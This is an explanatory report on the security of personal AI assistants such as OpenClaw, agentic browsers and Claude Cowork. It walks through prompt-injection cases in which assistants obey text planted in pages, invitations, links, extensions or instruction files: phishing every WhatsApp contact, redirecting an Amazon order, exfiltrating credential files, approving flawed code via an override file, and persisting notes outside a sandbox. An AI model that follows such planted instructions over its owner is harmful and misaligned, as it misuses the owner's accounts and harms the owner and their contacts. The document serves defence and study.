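# Attack surfaces of personal AI assistants: memory, plugins, folders, browser sessions and MCP servers

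## What a personal assistant can reach, and on whose authority

A personal AI assistant is a language-model program that acts for one owner, using that owner's accounts, files and devices. People use one for ordinary chores such as answering the school's email, scheduling a plumber or filling in a form. These chores require it to read private material and act in the owner's name. It gains most of this ability at once, when the owner signs it in, rather than chore by chore. Its attack surface is the set of routes by which information or commands reach or leave it, and several of these are open to strangers.

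An assistant consists mainly of a language model, which only produces text, and a harness, the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and stores its state. In the web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, the vendor runs the harness on its own servers, and the owner links mail, calendars or file stores to it through what the vendors call connectors. Other assistants run the harness on the owner's machine, where it can reach local files and programs directly.

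OpenClaw is the main example of an assistant on the owner's machine. It is a free, open-source program that its owner talks to through a messaging service such as Telegram or Discord. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published it in November 2025 under another name. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, call it the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026, with over 220,000 instances, and say it has full access to the local system and working links to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the owner's files. According to OpenClaw's security guidance in May 2026, the assistant can run arbitrary shell commands (typed orders to the operating system), read and write files, use the network and, if the owner connects WhatsApp, message anyone. By default it runs commands on the host machine without asking for approval. The developers say this default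 is intentional because they assume a single trusted owner.

OpenClaw typically relies on a hosted model such as Claude or Gemini, so even a harness running at home sends private text to a model provider at every step. A model could run on the device instead, but Chung and Badhe (2026) point out in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that local computation settles only where the computing happens. It leaves open who selects the material, what the assistant keeps afterwards and what its actions disclose.

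### The working cycle

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* page describes much the same sequence for a personal assistant. Suppose the owner types a request to move a dental appointment.

1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step: instructions, conversation, memory, file contents and tool results. It includes a description of every tool the model may request. OpenClaw also loads its skills and a handful of files that hold the assistant's persona, its operating rules, a profile of the owner and its memory.
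2. The model produces either a reply to the owner or a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here it might request a search of the mailbox for the dentist's name.
3. The harness runs the tool. Text turns into action at this point, and the action carries the owner's rights, because the harness holds the owner's credentials or runs under the owner's user account.
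4. The harness appends the result to the context and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a reply with no tool call in it.

Bolin notes that one request can set off hundreds of tool calls. In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, so a web page the agent opened early on is still part of the model's input many steps later, when the agent may be doing something different. The harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version only when it nears the model's input limit.

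The limits on step 3 vary by tool. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks a command can access. The sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers (separate programs that supply tools to the assistant), so those servers have to enforce their own limits. An owner who has read that the agent "runs in a sandbox" may therefore wrongly assume that the sandbox covers all of its tools.

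### Why instructions and data look alike

The context mixes text from sources with very different levels of authority, such as the vendor's rules, the owner's request and an email from a stranger. Developers try to keep these apart with roles, which are labels that mark a passage as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool. Text under a higher role should take priority over text under a lower one, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than instructions. But the model receives everything as one continuous stream of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. The labels are also tokens in that stream. Harnesses don't all sort messages the same way, either. Anthropic's agent software returns tool results to Claude in a "UserMessage", the message type that also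 carries input from the user.

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, which has largely been fixed. Careless websites pasted a visitor's entry into a database command, so a visitor could type a fragment of command language and the database would run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the entry to the database separately, so that it is never interpreted as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no place to apply such a fix, because inside the model there is no data and no instruction, "only ever 'next token'".

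In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content the assistant reads, and the model follows them as if the owner had given them. David C's example is a job applicant who, without accessing the recruiter's system, hides a line of text in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. An attacker can leave hostile instructions on a web page for an assistant to retrieve, or email them to the victim. The paper also covered the risk to personal assistants. A program that reads mail, has access to personal data and can send messages gives the attacker a way to deliver instructions, data to steal and a way to send it out. These attacks can work even if only the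 owner can message the assistant because, as OpenClaw's guidance warns, search results, attachments and pasted logs can also carry hostile instructions.

The style of a passage can override its role label. Ye and colleagues built small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role the model assigns to each token. They trained the classifiers on identical web text wrapped in different labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then labelled an entire conversation about gardening as user text and ran it through gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The classifiers still rated passages in the style of the model's own reasoning as reasoning, at 85% on average, and as user text at only 2%. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of test cases in which the harmful action was carried out)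 rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

In the same study, most models ignored an ordinary fake user command hidden in a web page, with attack success rates of 0 to 2%; the exception was gpt-oss-20b, at 26%. Rates rose to between 56% and 70% when the planted text also imitated the model's own reasoning. The researchers' explanation is that a model can resist an attack because it recognises where the text came from, or only because the wording resembles attacks in its training. The second kind of resistance fails when the wording changes. These attack tests used OpenAI models released in 2025 (gpt-oss, o4-mini and the GPT-5 family), so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models, but the warning against relying on low scores for familiar attacks is more likely to still apply.

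### Inherited authority

If a planted instruction gets through, the damage depends on what the assistant can do. Inherited authority is power to act that the assistant has because it runs as its owner, without anyone having granted that power for the task. In the dental appointment example, a permission limited to the task would cover one email thread and one calendar entry, but the assistant can read years of correspondence and send mail under the owner's name because that access came with the account.

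Hosted assistants show their users permission screens, which are easy to mistake for task permissions. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* describes two separate steps. The owner first connects a service, which gives the connector full access to it, and then allows the chatbot to use a particular tool, such as one that reads emails. The tool prompt resembles an app permission on a phone, but it limits only what the model can request, and the connector keeps its full access. People used to clicking through cookie banners also tend to choose "always allow", so a decision made on one occasion applies to all later ones.

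Even a carefully chosen permission usually specifies which source an assistant can read, but not what it can use the data for. Chung and Badhe give the example of calendar access, which lets an assistant read an event but doesn't limit whether it combines the event with email, stores a conclusion it drew from the two, or puts that conclusion in a message next month. For an assistant on the owner's machine, there may be no permission screen, because the operating system checks which user account a request comes from, and the assistant uses the owner's account.

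The obvious remedy is to make the assistant ask before every consequential action. That would restore something like a task permission, but it would make the assistant less convenient, and it works only while the owner reads the prompts. Privacy International harshly criticizes vendors who advise users to monitor the assistant and stop it if it behaves unexpectedly. The criticism seems fair, since the product's selling point is that the owner doesn't have to watch it.

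### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this problem, the confused deputy, long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a runnable form, was in a directory called SYSX, which also held the billing records. Staff gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX so that it could collect statistics on how customers used the programming language. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. When one customer named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

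The compiler used its right to access that file on behalf of a customer who had no such right. A program becomes a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its legitimate authority to do something they have no authority to do themselves.

Hardy explains why the easy repairs fail. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files and would acquire more. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when somebody else added the licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its licence and its customer, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more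 than two sources of authority.

His preferred solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one.

An assistant is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler, since it acts with its owner's authority and the request may come from anyone whose words have entered the context. In the compiler, separate lines of code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. The assistant's case is harder because a language model produces each tool call from the whole mixed context, and nothing in the call reliably identifies the person whose wishes it serves. David C therefore calls the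 model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends limits, enforced outside the model, on what it can do.

A simple rule came out of an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose access to every tool the owner would not let the stranger use. The rule is sound, but it also blocks some tasks the owner wants done. Under a strict reading, for example, the assistant could no longer move an appointment on its own when the dentist's receptionist writes to propose a new time.

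### Three questions for every path

Paths differ in who can write to them, who can read from them, and whose authority the assistant uses when it acts through them. Anyone who can write to a path may get instructions into the assistant's context, and anyone who can read from it may learn what the assistant puts there. The authority limits how much harm the assistant can do. A path often runs in both directions. For example, a calendar invitation brings a stranger's text in, and an edit to the event sends the assistant's text to every guest.

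Apart from mail and calendar, six kinds of path need defining:

- A browser session is a browser in which the owner has already signed in, so that websites accept the assistant's clicks as the owner's.
- A connected folder holds files that the assistant may read or change, and often synchronises them with other devices or people.
- Persistent memory is a store that the assistant keeps between sessions and loads into later contexts.
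- A plugin is code that extends the harness; in OpenClaw it runs inside the same process as the harness itself.
- A skill is an installable folder of written instructions for the assistant, often with scripts.
- An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to an assistant through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such links.

This invented example includes most of these attack surfaces. Ruth runs an assistant on her laptop that uses a hosted model. It has access to her mail and calendar, and it can control a browser in which she is signed in to her bank and several shops. She shares a synchronised folder with her brother Colin, where they keep papers about their mother's care. The assistant keeps a memory file. Ruth has installed one skill, which files household bills, and connected two MCP servers: a local one that searches documents on her laptop, and a remote one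 through which a grocery company takes orders. She has no plugins.

| Path | Who can write to it | Who can read from it | Authority the assistant uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail and calendar | Anyone who has Ruth's address | Ruth, and everyone the assistant writes to or invites | Ruth's mail account |
| Shared folder | Ruth, Colin, the assistant, programs on either computer | The same people and programs | Ruth's file rights, with changes copied to Colin |
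| Signed-in browser | The authors of any page it opens, including commenters | Any site that receives a form or a request | Ruth's logins |
| Memory file | The assistant, Ruth, programs running as Ruth | The same, and the model provider | Ruth's user account; the contents can steer later actions on every other path |
| Bill-filing skill | Its author, and any program that can edit its folder | Programs running as Ruth | Ruth's user account, if it contains scripts |
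| Local MCP server | Its developer, and the authors of the documents it returns | The server, and any service it contacts | Ruth's user account |
| Remote MCP server | The grocery company, and anyone whose text it passes on | The grocery company | Ruth's account with the company |

Owners are most likely to make mistakes in the column of writers, because it has to include people whose text someone else brings in. Colin means his sister Ruth no harm, but if he saves a care agency's brochure in the shared folder, the agency's words can enter the context of a program that has access to Ruth's mailbox and bank login, even though Ruth has never dealt with the agency.

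## Browser sessions: acting as the signed-in user

Ruth's assistant can get into her bank account without knowing her password, because her browser is already signed in. When she last signed in, the bank's server checked her password and gave the browser a token, a long random string that identifies that sign-in. The browser keeps the token in a cookie, a small record it stores for one website and sends with every later request to that site. The session lasts as long as the site accepts the token, and until it ends the site treats every request from the browser as coming from Ruth. The site asks for her password again, or for a code from her phone, only for actions that the bank has decided need a fresh check, such as paying a new recipient.

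A browser profile stores cookies, browsing history, saved passwords and extensions. An assistant that works in the owner's everyday profile gets access to all of the owner's open sessions, including forgotten ones. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tested seven browsers with assistants and found that every assistant saw web pages as the signed-in user would. Two of them, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension and the agent mode of OpenAI's Atlas browser, could also read a password that the user had typed and the page displayed as dots.

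Vendors block some browser functions. On a help page quoted by Futurism, OpenAI wrote that agent mode could not run code in the browser, download files, open the computer's file system or use saved passwords, and that it would not be logged in to any account without the user's specific approval. Blocking saved passwords protects less than it seems to, because an assistant doesn't need the password when a session is already open.

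### The same-origin policy

Keeping dozens of sessions open in one browser is safe only if one website cannot use another's session. Browsers have enforced this since 1995 through the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme (http or https), host name and port number. The browser labels each page's data and scripts (the programs that run inside the page) with the page's origin. When a script requests data, the browser compares their labels and blocks access unless all three parts match. Two pages in different directories of one site share an origin, but the http and https versions of the same page do not.

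The policy also applies to outside content, such as advertisements, that websites often embed in a frame (an "iframe"). On a mail site, it prevents an advertiser's script in the frame from reading the surrounding email, as well as preventing the mail site's scripts from reading the advertisement.

Users can still move data themselves. If Ruth copies her account number from the bank's page and pastes it into a plumber's form, the browser will not stop her. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a manual flow and distinguishes it from the automated flows that the policy is meant to stop.

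An assistant is software, like a page's scripts, but it belongs to no page and works on the user's side of the browser, where the same-origin policy does not apply. It reads site A, keeps what it read in its context, and then clicks and types on site B. If text on site B gets the model to type in what it read on site A, site B receives private data that the browser stops its scripts from reading. This happens without any script breaking the policy or the user choosing to share the data.

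Instructions on one site can also lead an assistant to act on another. This revives cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site, such as a bank, with the user's cookies attached. LayerX, a browser security firm, found that a forged request of this kind could write to ChatGPT's memory. Websites mostly stopped such attacks by putting a secret value in each form that other sites' pages cannot read. An assistant bypasses this defence because it opens the real form, which contains the secret value, and submits it as the user would.

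Security researchers differ in how strongly they state the conclusion. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats every website as a separate trust zone that the policy should keep isolated. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* goes further, claiming that such browsers "erase that wall by design". Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue more cautiously that where an assistant can reach across origins, the policy is only as strong as the assistant's resistance to prompt injection. On this view, the browser still restricts scripts, and a model that never followed planted instructions would leave most of the protection in place. The argument therefore depends on which assistants can reach across origins and how often planted text makes them do so.

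### Which assistants cross between sites

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, both at the University of Washington, ran their tests in late January and early February 2026 and presented the results at a workshop in April. They built pages on two domains, with different statements about which animals a fictional Alice likes. On one page Alice liked cats, and a frame from the other domain mentioned horses. If an assistant included horses in its answer, it had read the frame. The researchers counted a behaviour as present if they saw it once, and repeated each failed attempt at least three times in a new chat.

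| Assistant | Reads a frame from another site | Reads a tab from another site | Types into a page when the user asks | Types what the page asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
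| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

An attacker who wants to steal data needs an assistant that can both read across sites and type. Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet (a browser from the search company Perplexity) could do both. Edge's assistant read other tabs freely but could not type into a page. Firefox's assistant received only the text of the outer page, and only when the user clicked a button to summarise it. These limits made it the safest but also the least useful.

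The researchers stole text on Atlas in both directions, from the frame to the outer page and from the outer page to the frame. Theft by the frame is the greater worry because sensitive sites generally block unrelated sites from embedding them, but many pages with private content carry third-party ads.

The last column of the table needs some caution because the user in that test told the assistant to take any actions the page specified, which made injection much easier than in a real attack. The refusals are weak evidence too, because the researchers did not try sophisticated injections. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. The experiment did lack one, but the study was about what happens once an injection succeeds, and it did establish that. Google, Microsoft and Brave sent what the researchers call thoughtful responses. According to the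 University of Washington, Perplexity also declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes one of the browsers tested, paid for part of the work.

Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how often assistants leaked private data from one page to another. In each run, the user first had the assistant do an ordinary task on a page with private data, such as a pharmacy account or a mailbox, and then a second task on a page where an attacker had planted text, such as a Reddit thread. All the pages were imitations. A run counted as a leak only if the exact private data the attacker wanted ended up on the second page. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

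The leak rate depended heavily on how much of the page the attacker controlled. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms, where the attacker wrote the whole form, and in 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages, where the attacker could only post. A person had to operate the commercial browsers by hand, so the researchers tested each pairing of sites only three times, too few to make the result for any one pairing reliable. The totals are more reliable, but they describe models that the vendors have since replaced, so they may overstate or understate the risk today.

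The same study also ran tests without an attacker. When the assistant visited the two pages in turn, with no planted text in either, no private data crossed. When the private page sat in a frame inside the other page, and the user asked for a summary of everything in view to go into a text box, the open-source browser BrowserOS copied private data across every time. The frame result is weak evidence of misbehaviour, since the user had asked for the whole page. But the result from separate pages supports Roesner and Kohlbrenner's version of the argument over Zenity's: an assistant that can cross between sites does not leak by itself, and the danger comes from planted instructions.

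### Zenity's attacks on Atlas

At the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, the cybersecurity firm Zenity showed what such text can do with real services. Its researchers considered Atlas the best protected of the browsers they had tested.

In the first attack, the user asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A stranger's comment under the post directs Atlas to a website the attacker controls, which presents further steps as part of the sign-up. Atlas follows these steps to WhatsApp Web, where the user is already signed in. It then reads the contact list and sends a phishing message to every contact. Zenity calls this technique intent collision. The hostile text presents the attacker's goal as a step towards the user's request, and the model merges the two into one plan. The attack did not exploit a flaw in WhatsApp, and encryption did not stop it, because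 the messages were sent from the user's signed-in session.

Atlas had four safeguards against the attack: a check of page content, a filter for prompt injection, a check on whether the user meant to act on a sensitive site, and a system prompt instruction to ask before sending a message. All four relied on a model's judgement of text, and the researchers found wording and layouts that got past each one. Atlas sent the messages while its interface still marked WhatsApp as sensitive.

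The second attack used a similar comment to send Atlas to Amazon. Atlas filled the cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, but it would not click the purchase button. Zenity Labs attribute this to a limit in Atlas's code, which they could not break in a couple of days of trying. The limit did not cover ordering through Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, which completed the order when they had Atlas ask it to. Rufus mistook the request for the customer's own, so it was as much a confused deputy as Atlas.

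Zenity reported both attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026. OpenAI acknowledged them on 17 February, citing "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments". By August, according to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, OpenAI was saying that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year and extended them to browsing in the newer ChatGPT app. Zenity maintains that no patch exists, because the browser is designed to read content and act on it. These statements can both be true, since better filters would make the attack harder without changing that design. By then OpenAI had announced that it would discontinue Atlas on 9 August in favour of a Chrome extension and its desktop app. Zenity's demonstrations therefore apply to a discontinued product, and its successors need to be tested separately.

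The two cases are among more than 20 issues that Gulf News reports in browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. The consequences range from access to local files and password managers to unapproved purchases. CTech describes a demonstration in which a malicious email led Claude in Chrome to extract Gmail data and share the user's Google Drive with the attacker.

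A count of issues across five vendors shows that the problem is widespread, but doesn't measure how often an attack works. Zenity has a commercial interest in alarming people, and its researchers could retry each attack on their own accounts until it succeeded. But real attackers can do the same, since they need only an account of their own to practise on before making a single attempt on the victim.

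### Pages, links and extensions

Hostile instructions reach a browser assistant by at least three routes, and a defence against one may do nothing about the others.

The first is content that the assistant reads during a task, as in the attacks on Atlas. In one case from PleaseFix, Zenity's name for a family of such flaws in several browsers, the content was a calendar invitation. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how a user asked Comet to accept a meeting, and text further down in the invitation sent Comet to the attacker's website. Instructions there directed it to the user's disk, where it could open files at addresses that begin with file://, just as it opened web pages. Comet found and read a file of credentials, then sent the contents to the attacker's server by opening a web address that contained them. In one version of the attack, it displayed a warning only after the data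 had left, and in another, which ran in the background, it displayed no warning.

Perplexity classed the flaw as critical and added a hard block to Comet's code that stops the assistant from opening file:// addresses, whatever its instructions, while still letting users open them. The first patch arrived on 23 January 2026, three months after Zenity's report. Within days Zenity found a variant of the address that bypassed it, and on 13 February Zenity confirmed that a second patch worked. The block is a good fix because it does not depend on the model recognising an attack, but it protects only files on the disk. It does not stop an invitation that gets the assistant to visit a signed-in website.

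An attacker can deliver instructions through a link, without a hostile page. In CometJacking, which became public in October 2025, the attacker put the instructions in the web address's query string, the part that holds the search terms on a search site. One click on the link sent them to Comet's assistant as a request. Roesner and Kohlbrenner list CometJacking among the prompt injections that have fooled these browsers, along with a report from the same month that fake addresses could make Atlas carry out hidden commands. Attacks through links should be easier to block than attacks through page content, because an assistant has to read pages to be useful, but a browser can hold a request that arrives in a link until the user has seen it.

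The third route takes over the channel that carries the owner's requests. Browser assistants usually accept commands from a page or component that the vendor runs, and they trust whatever comes from it. In BragJack, an attack that Gal Weizman of Forever Security made public in September 2026, a malicious extension inserts its own code into the vendor's trusted page and can then send the assistant any request. The extension uses fairly ordinary permissions that let it alter pages and network requests. Xakep's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026), a Russian account of the work, lists five affected products: Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome.

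Comet's assistant trusted several of Perplexity's domains, including a test site with weaker protection than the main site, and Weizman's extension put its code on that test site. According to Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome*, the captured assistant in the demonstration opened the test account's mailbox, summarised the last five emails and sent the summary to another address. In Chrome, the extension became able to read local files and take screenshots, well beyond its own permissions.

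Weizman calls this "prompt forcing" to distinguish it from prompt injection. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages doesn't help here, because the request arrives through the same channel as the owner's requests and looks exactly like them. Only the browser or the vendor's own code can check who sent it.

The attack works only if the victim has already installed the malicious extension, and Xakep reports no known use outside research. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft has fixed the one in Edge. The flaws in Comet, Opera Neon and Claude had no public vulnerability identifiers when the research was published, which makes it harder for users to check whether their installed version is safe.

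Claude's Chrome extension has had similar vulnerabilities before. ShadowPrompt, which Anthropic has patched, also exploited the extension's trust in the sender of a request. CyberScoop reported that LayerX found a separate bug that let any other extension, even one without special permissions, plant hidden instructions for Claude. Users who judge extensions by the permissions they request would have had no reason to suspect one that exploited this bug.

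### What the remedies leave open

A separate browser profile is a simple precaution that works even if the model is fooled. The profile has its own cookies, so the assistant starts with no sessions, and the owner signs it in only where a chore requires it. Ruth could give her assistant a profile signed in to one grocery shop. A planted instruction could still make the assistant misuse her account at the shop, but the profile would contain no bank session.

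A separate profile protects the owner only as long as it stays signed in to few accounts. Adding email is particularly risky because many websites send password-reset links to the owner's address, so a program that can read the mailbox can get into accounts that were never in the profile. A separate profile also doesn't protect local files. In PleaseFix, Comet could access the disk without a signed-in session until Perplexity blocked that access.

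Signed-out operation goes further by letting the assistant browse without the owner's account credentials. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described the Atlas version to users at launch, according to Fortune (2025). In this mode, an injected instruction can't make the assistant act through the owner's accounts. The assistant can't use them for legitimate tasks either, so the mode suits research and comparison shopping but is useless for answering the school's email. It also doesn't protect anything the owner has typed into the conversation. People may forget which mode they are in, since the logged-in state in Atlas was a persistent setting, and an owner who switched it on for one errand left it on for the next.

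Site lists let the assistant use signed-in sessions but limit which sites it may visit. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from some sensitive categories of sites, including banking. The Decoder notes that Comet lets users choose which domains to block. Google's design for Chrome restricts the assistant to origins related to the task, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how the browser decides which origins are related, or whether hostile text could influence the decision.

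Blocking bank websites prevents the most expensive accidents but does less to stop leaks, because data can leave through any site where the assistant is allowed to type. Wang, Chen and colleagues sent stolen data to imitations of X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, which few owners would think to block. A list of permitted sites is stricter than a list of blocked ones, but it stops the assistant whenever a task requires a site that isn't listed, and owners will be tempted to keep adding to it.

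The most familiar safeguard is asking the owner to confirm purchases and messages, but its value depends heavily on whether the request comes from the model, from code or from the shop. Atlas's rule about messages was an instruction to the model, and Zenity got the model to disregard it. The limit on the purchase button was in code and held, but it did not cover the request to Rufus or the delivery address, which Atlas changed without resistance. A request to confirm the order itself, sent by the shop to the owner's phone, would catch both.

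The owner still has to read the prompts, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite older research in which people overlooked security warnings and grew careless as the number of prompts increased. OpenAI's "Watch Mode", which is meant to keep users aware while the assistant works on sensitive sites, has the same weakness.

Asking users fewer, better-timed questions might help. SOPGuard, a prototype that Wang, Chen and colleagues built into BrowserOS, labels everything the assistant reads with its origin and carries those labels over to whatever the model writes from it. It asks the user only when the assistant is about to put data from one origin into a page from another. In their tests, this cut violations to zero and added between 2% and 6% to running time. The result depends on users reading the question and refusing when they should. SOPGuard also checks for data transfers, so an instruction that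 only makes the assistant press a button on a signed-in site, without moving data, might not trigger a question.

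## Connected folders: files as data and as instructions

A bank can ask Ruth for a fresh code before it pays a new recipient. Files rarely have a second check like this, so how much an assistant can do with them depends on which folders the owner connects and how strictly the harness limits the assistant to those folders.

### What a folder grant covers

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office and household work, can access local files only in folders the owner has connected. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Claude can read, write and permanently delete files in those folders. It must ask before permanently deleting a file in every approval mode. But overwriting a file can also destroy its contents, and in the mode that skips approvals, nothing checks ordinary writes.

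Access to a folder normally includes every subfolder. According to Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*, the assistant in the edition of Claude Desktop for third-party platforms can read, create and change files anywhere inside an attached folder. Owners tend to think of the files they see when they open a folder, and may forget the old tax returns three levels down.

A folder can also contain symbolic links, which are entries that point to another file or folder. A program that opens a link gets the target, which may be elsewhere on the disk. Claude Desktop works out a folder's real location before it lets a user attach it, so a link cannot bring in a folder that an administrator has ruled out. That check happens when the user attaches the folder. Links inside a folder that the assistant already uses are a separate problem, and several assistants handled them badly in 2026.

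Shared and synchronised folders also widen the access a user grants. The sync program copies other people's changes onto the owner's disk, where the changed files look like any others, and sends the assistant's edits back to everyone else. Network drives raise the same problem, and Claude Desktop allows them. On Windows, only the user can attach one, through the folder picker, a rule Anthropic calls a security boundary. On macOS, Claude Desktop currently treats network drives as local folders.

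Cowork also runs tasks on Anthropic's servers, so the contents of any local file that Claude opens leave the computer, as they would with any hosted model.

### One task, a standing grant or the whole disk

The narrowest grant of folder access lasts for one task. Claude Desktop on third-party platforms comes close, since users attach folders to a particular session. An administrator can limit users to folders in certain locations or forbid local folders.

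Standing access to a folder continues after the task that prompted it ends. Cowork supports projects tied to a local folder. According to Anthropic's notes on the web and mobile versions, a scheduled task can read and write in connected folders whenever the desktop app is open. A folder that a user connected to sort receipts could therefore be open to a task that runs months later while the user is out.

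OpenClaw can access the whole machine by default, so it needs no folder grant. Users of more restricted products can give the assistant nearly as much access by attaching their entire home folder, which Claude Desktop permits unless an administrator has set a limit.

Limiting an assistant's folder access leaves less for an attacker to steal or damage. This works only if the limit also applies to the assistant's other tools. In PleaseFix, Comet reached files on the disk through its browser without being granted access to any folder.

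### Three roles for one file

The files in a connected folder can play three roles:

- A data file is one that the assistant opens to do its task. The harness adds the contents to the context as tool output, the least trusted kind of message.
- An instruction file is one that the harness loads as standing guidance, often without the model asking for it. AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md are common names.
- A configuration file changes the harness itself. It can determine which commands run without approval, which MCP servers start and where the harness looks for further instructions.

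The sentence "invoices from this care agency are already approved" is a claim by the agency when it appears in a brochure, and the model should treat it with suspicion, but in an instruction file it becomes a rule that appears to come from Ruth. A configuration entry that lets the payment tool run without approval removes even the approval prompt, regardless of how the model assesses the agency.

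Harnesses differ in how much authority they give an instruction file. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, planted random strings in files and intercepted the requests that each harness sent to its model. Codex and Claude Code placed a project's instruction file in a user message, with the same standing as the owner's request. OpenClaw, Kimi CLI, OpenCode and Qwen Code placed it at system level, above that request. In principle, a hostile instruction file in an OpenClaw workspace therefore takes priority over the owner's request.

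### How data becomes instruction or configuration

Whether an assistant treats a file as data or as instructions depends mostly on the file's name and location, so a file's role can change without any change to its contents. When Claude Code read any file in a directory, it also loaded any CLAUDE.md it found there. An assistant that unpacks a downloaded archive and reads one page may therefore load instructions written by the archive's author. Gemini CLI searched subfolders for instruction files when it started. Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline (a programming assistant) also put lists of file names into the context as user-level text, so an attacker could write an instruction in the name of a file that nobody opened.

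A new file can also override an existing one. Codex ignores AGENTS.md if the same directory contains AGENTS.override.md. Li and colleagues set up an automatic code review and submitted a change that contained a security hole along with an override file. Codex followed the override, skipped the directory with the hole and approved the change. When they submitted the same code without the override, Codex reported the hole.

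The assistant may also rewrite an instruction file itself, if text in a data file directs it to add a line. In Cowork, Claude can update a folder's instructions on its own during a session, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*. This is convenient when Ruth corrects the way it names files, but it also means that an edit to the instructions won't look unusual.

The same method can also change an assistant's configuration. Ten of the 12 harnesses that Li and colleagues examined could change their own configuration files in autonomous mode, in which the assistant acts without asking at each step. Claude Code and Aider, another programming assistant, still required approval for these changes.

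### Context privilege escalation

Two papers from August and September 2026 study what happens when hostile text gains authority in this way. Li and colleagues call this context privilege escalation. They describe each source of context as a triple (s, ρ, σ) of content, message role and scope, where scope means how widely and how long the harness will use the source. An attack copies content from source *j* to source *k*, so that s<sub>k</sub> ≃ s<sub>j</sub>, and can raise the role or the scope.

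- In message-role escalation, ρ<sub>j</sub> < ρ<sub>k</sub>: the content returns in a more trusted kind of message. For example, text that arrived as tool output comes back as a user message.
- In cross-scope escalation, σ<sub>j</sub> < σ<sub>k</sub>: the content moves from a single session to a project, or from a project to everything the user does.

In one demonstration, a user runs Gemini CLI in a sandbox on an unfamiliar project, after checking the obvious instruction files by hand. Gemini CLI finds another instruction file deep in the subfolders, containing an instruction to save a note with global scope. The tool that saves notes can write outside the sandbox, so it adds the note to the instruction file in the user's home directory. Gemini CLI then loads the note in every later session, even if the user deletes the project.

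Ye and colleagues showed that a model can misread a correct role label. In message-role escalation, the label itself is wrong, so even a model that follows role labels perfectly will follow the attacker's instructions.

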